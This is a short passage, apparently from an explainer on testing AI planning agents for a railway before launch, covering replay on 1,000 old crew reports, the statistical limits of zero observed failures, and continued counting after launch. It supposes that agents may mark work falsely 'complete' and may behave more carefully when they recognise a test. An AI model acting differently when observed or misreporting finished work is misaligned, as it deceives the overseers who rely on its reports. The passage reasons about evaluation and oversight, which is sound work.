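Before launch, the railway could run its planners and checker on 1,000 old crew reports, including the ambiguous ones, and repeat this for every new model. This would be much better evidence than any public collection of incidents. But a thousand runs without a false "complete" would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 36 false entries a year, and the agents might be more careful with old reports if they recognise a test. The manager therefore has to keep counting false entries after the launch.
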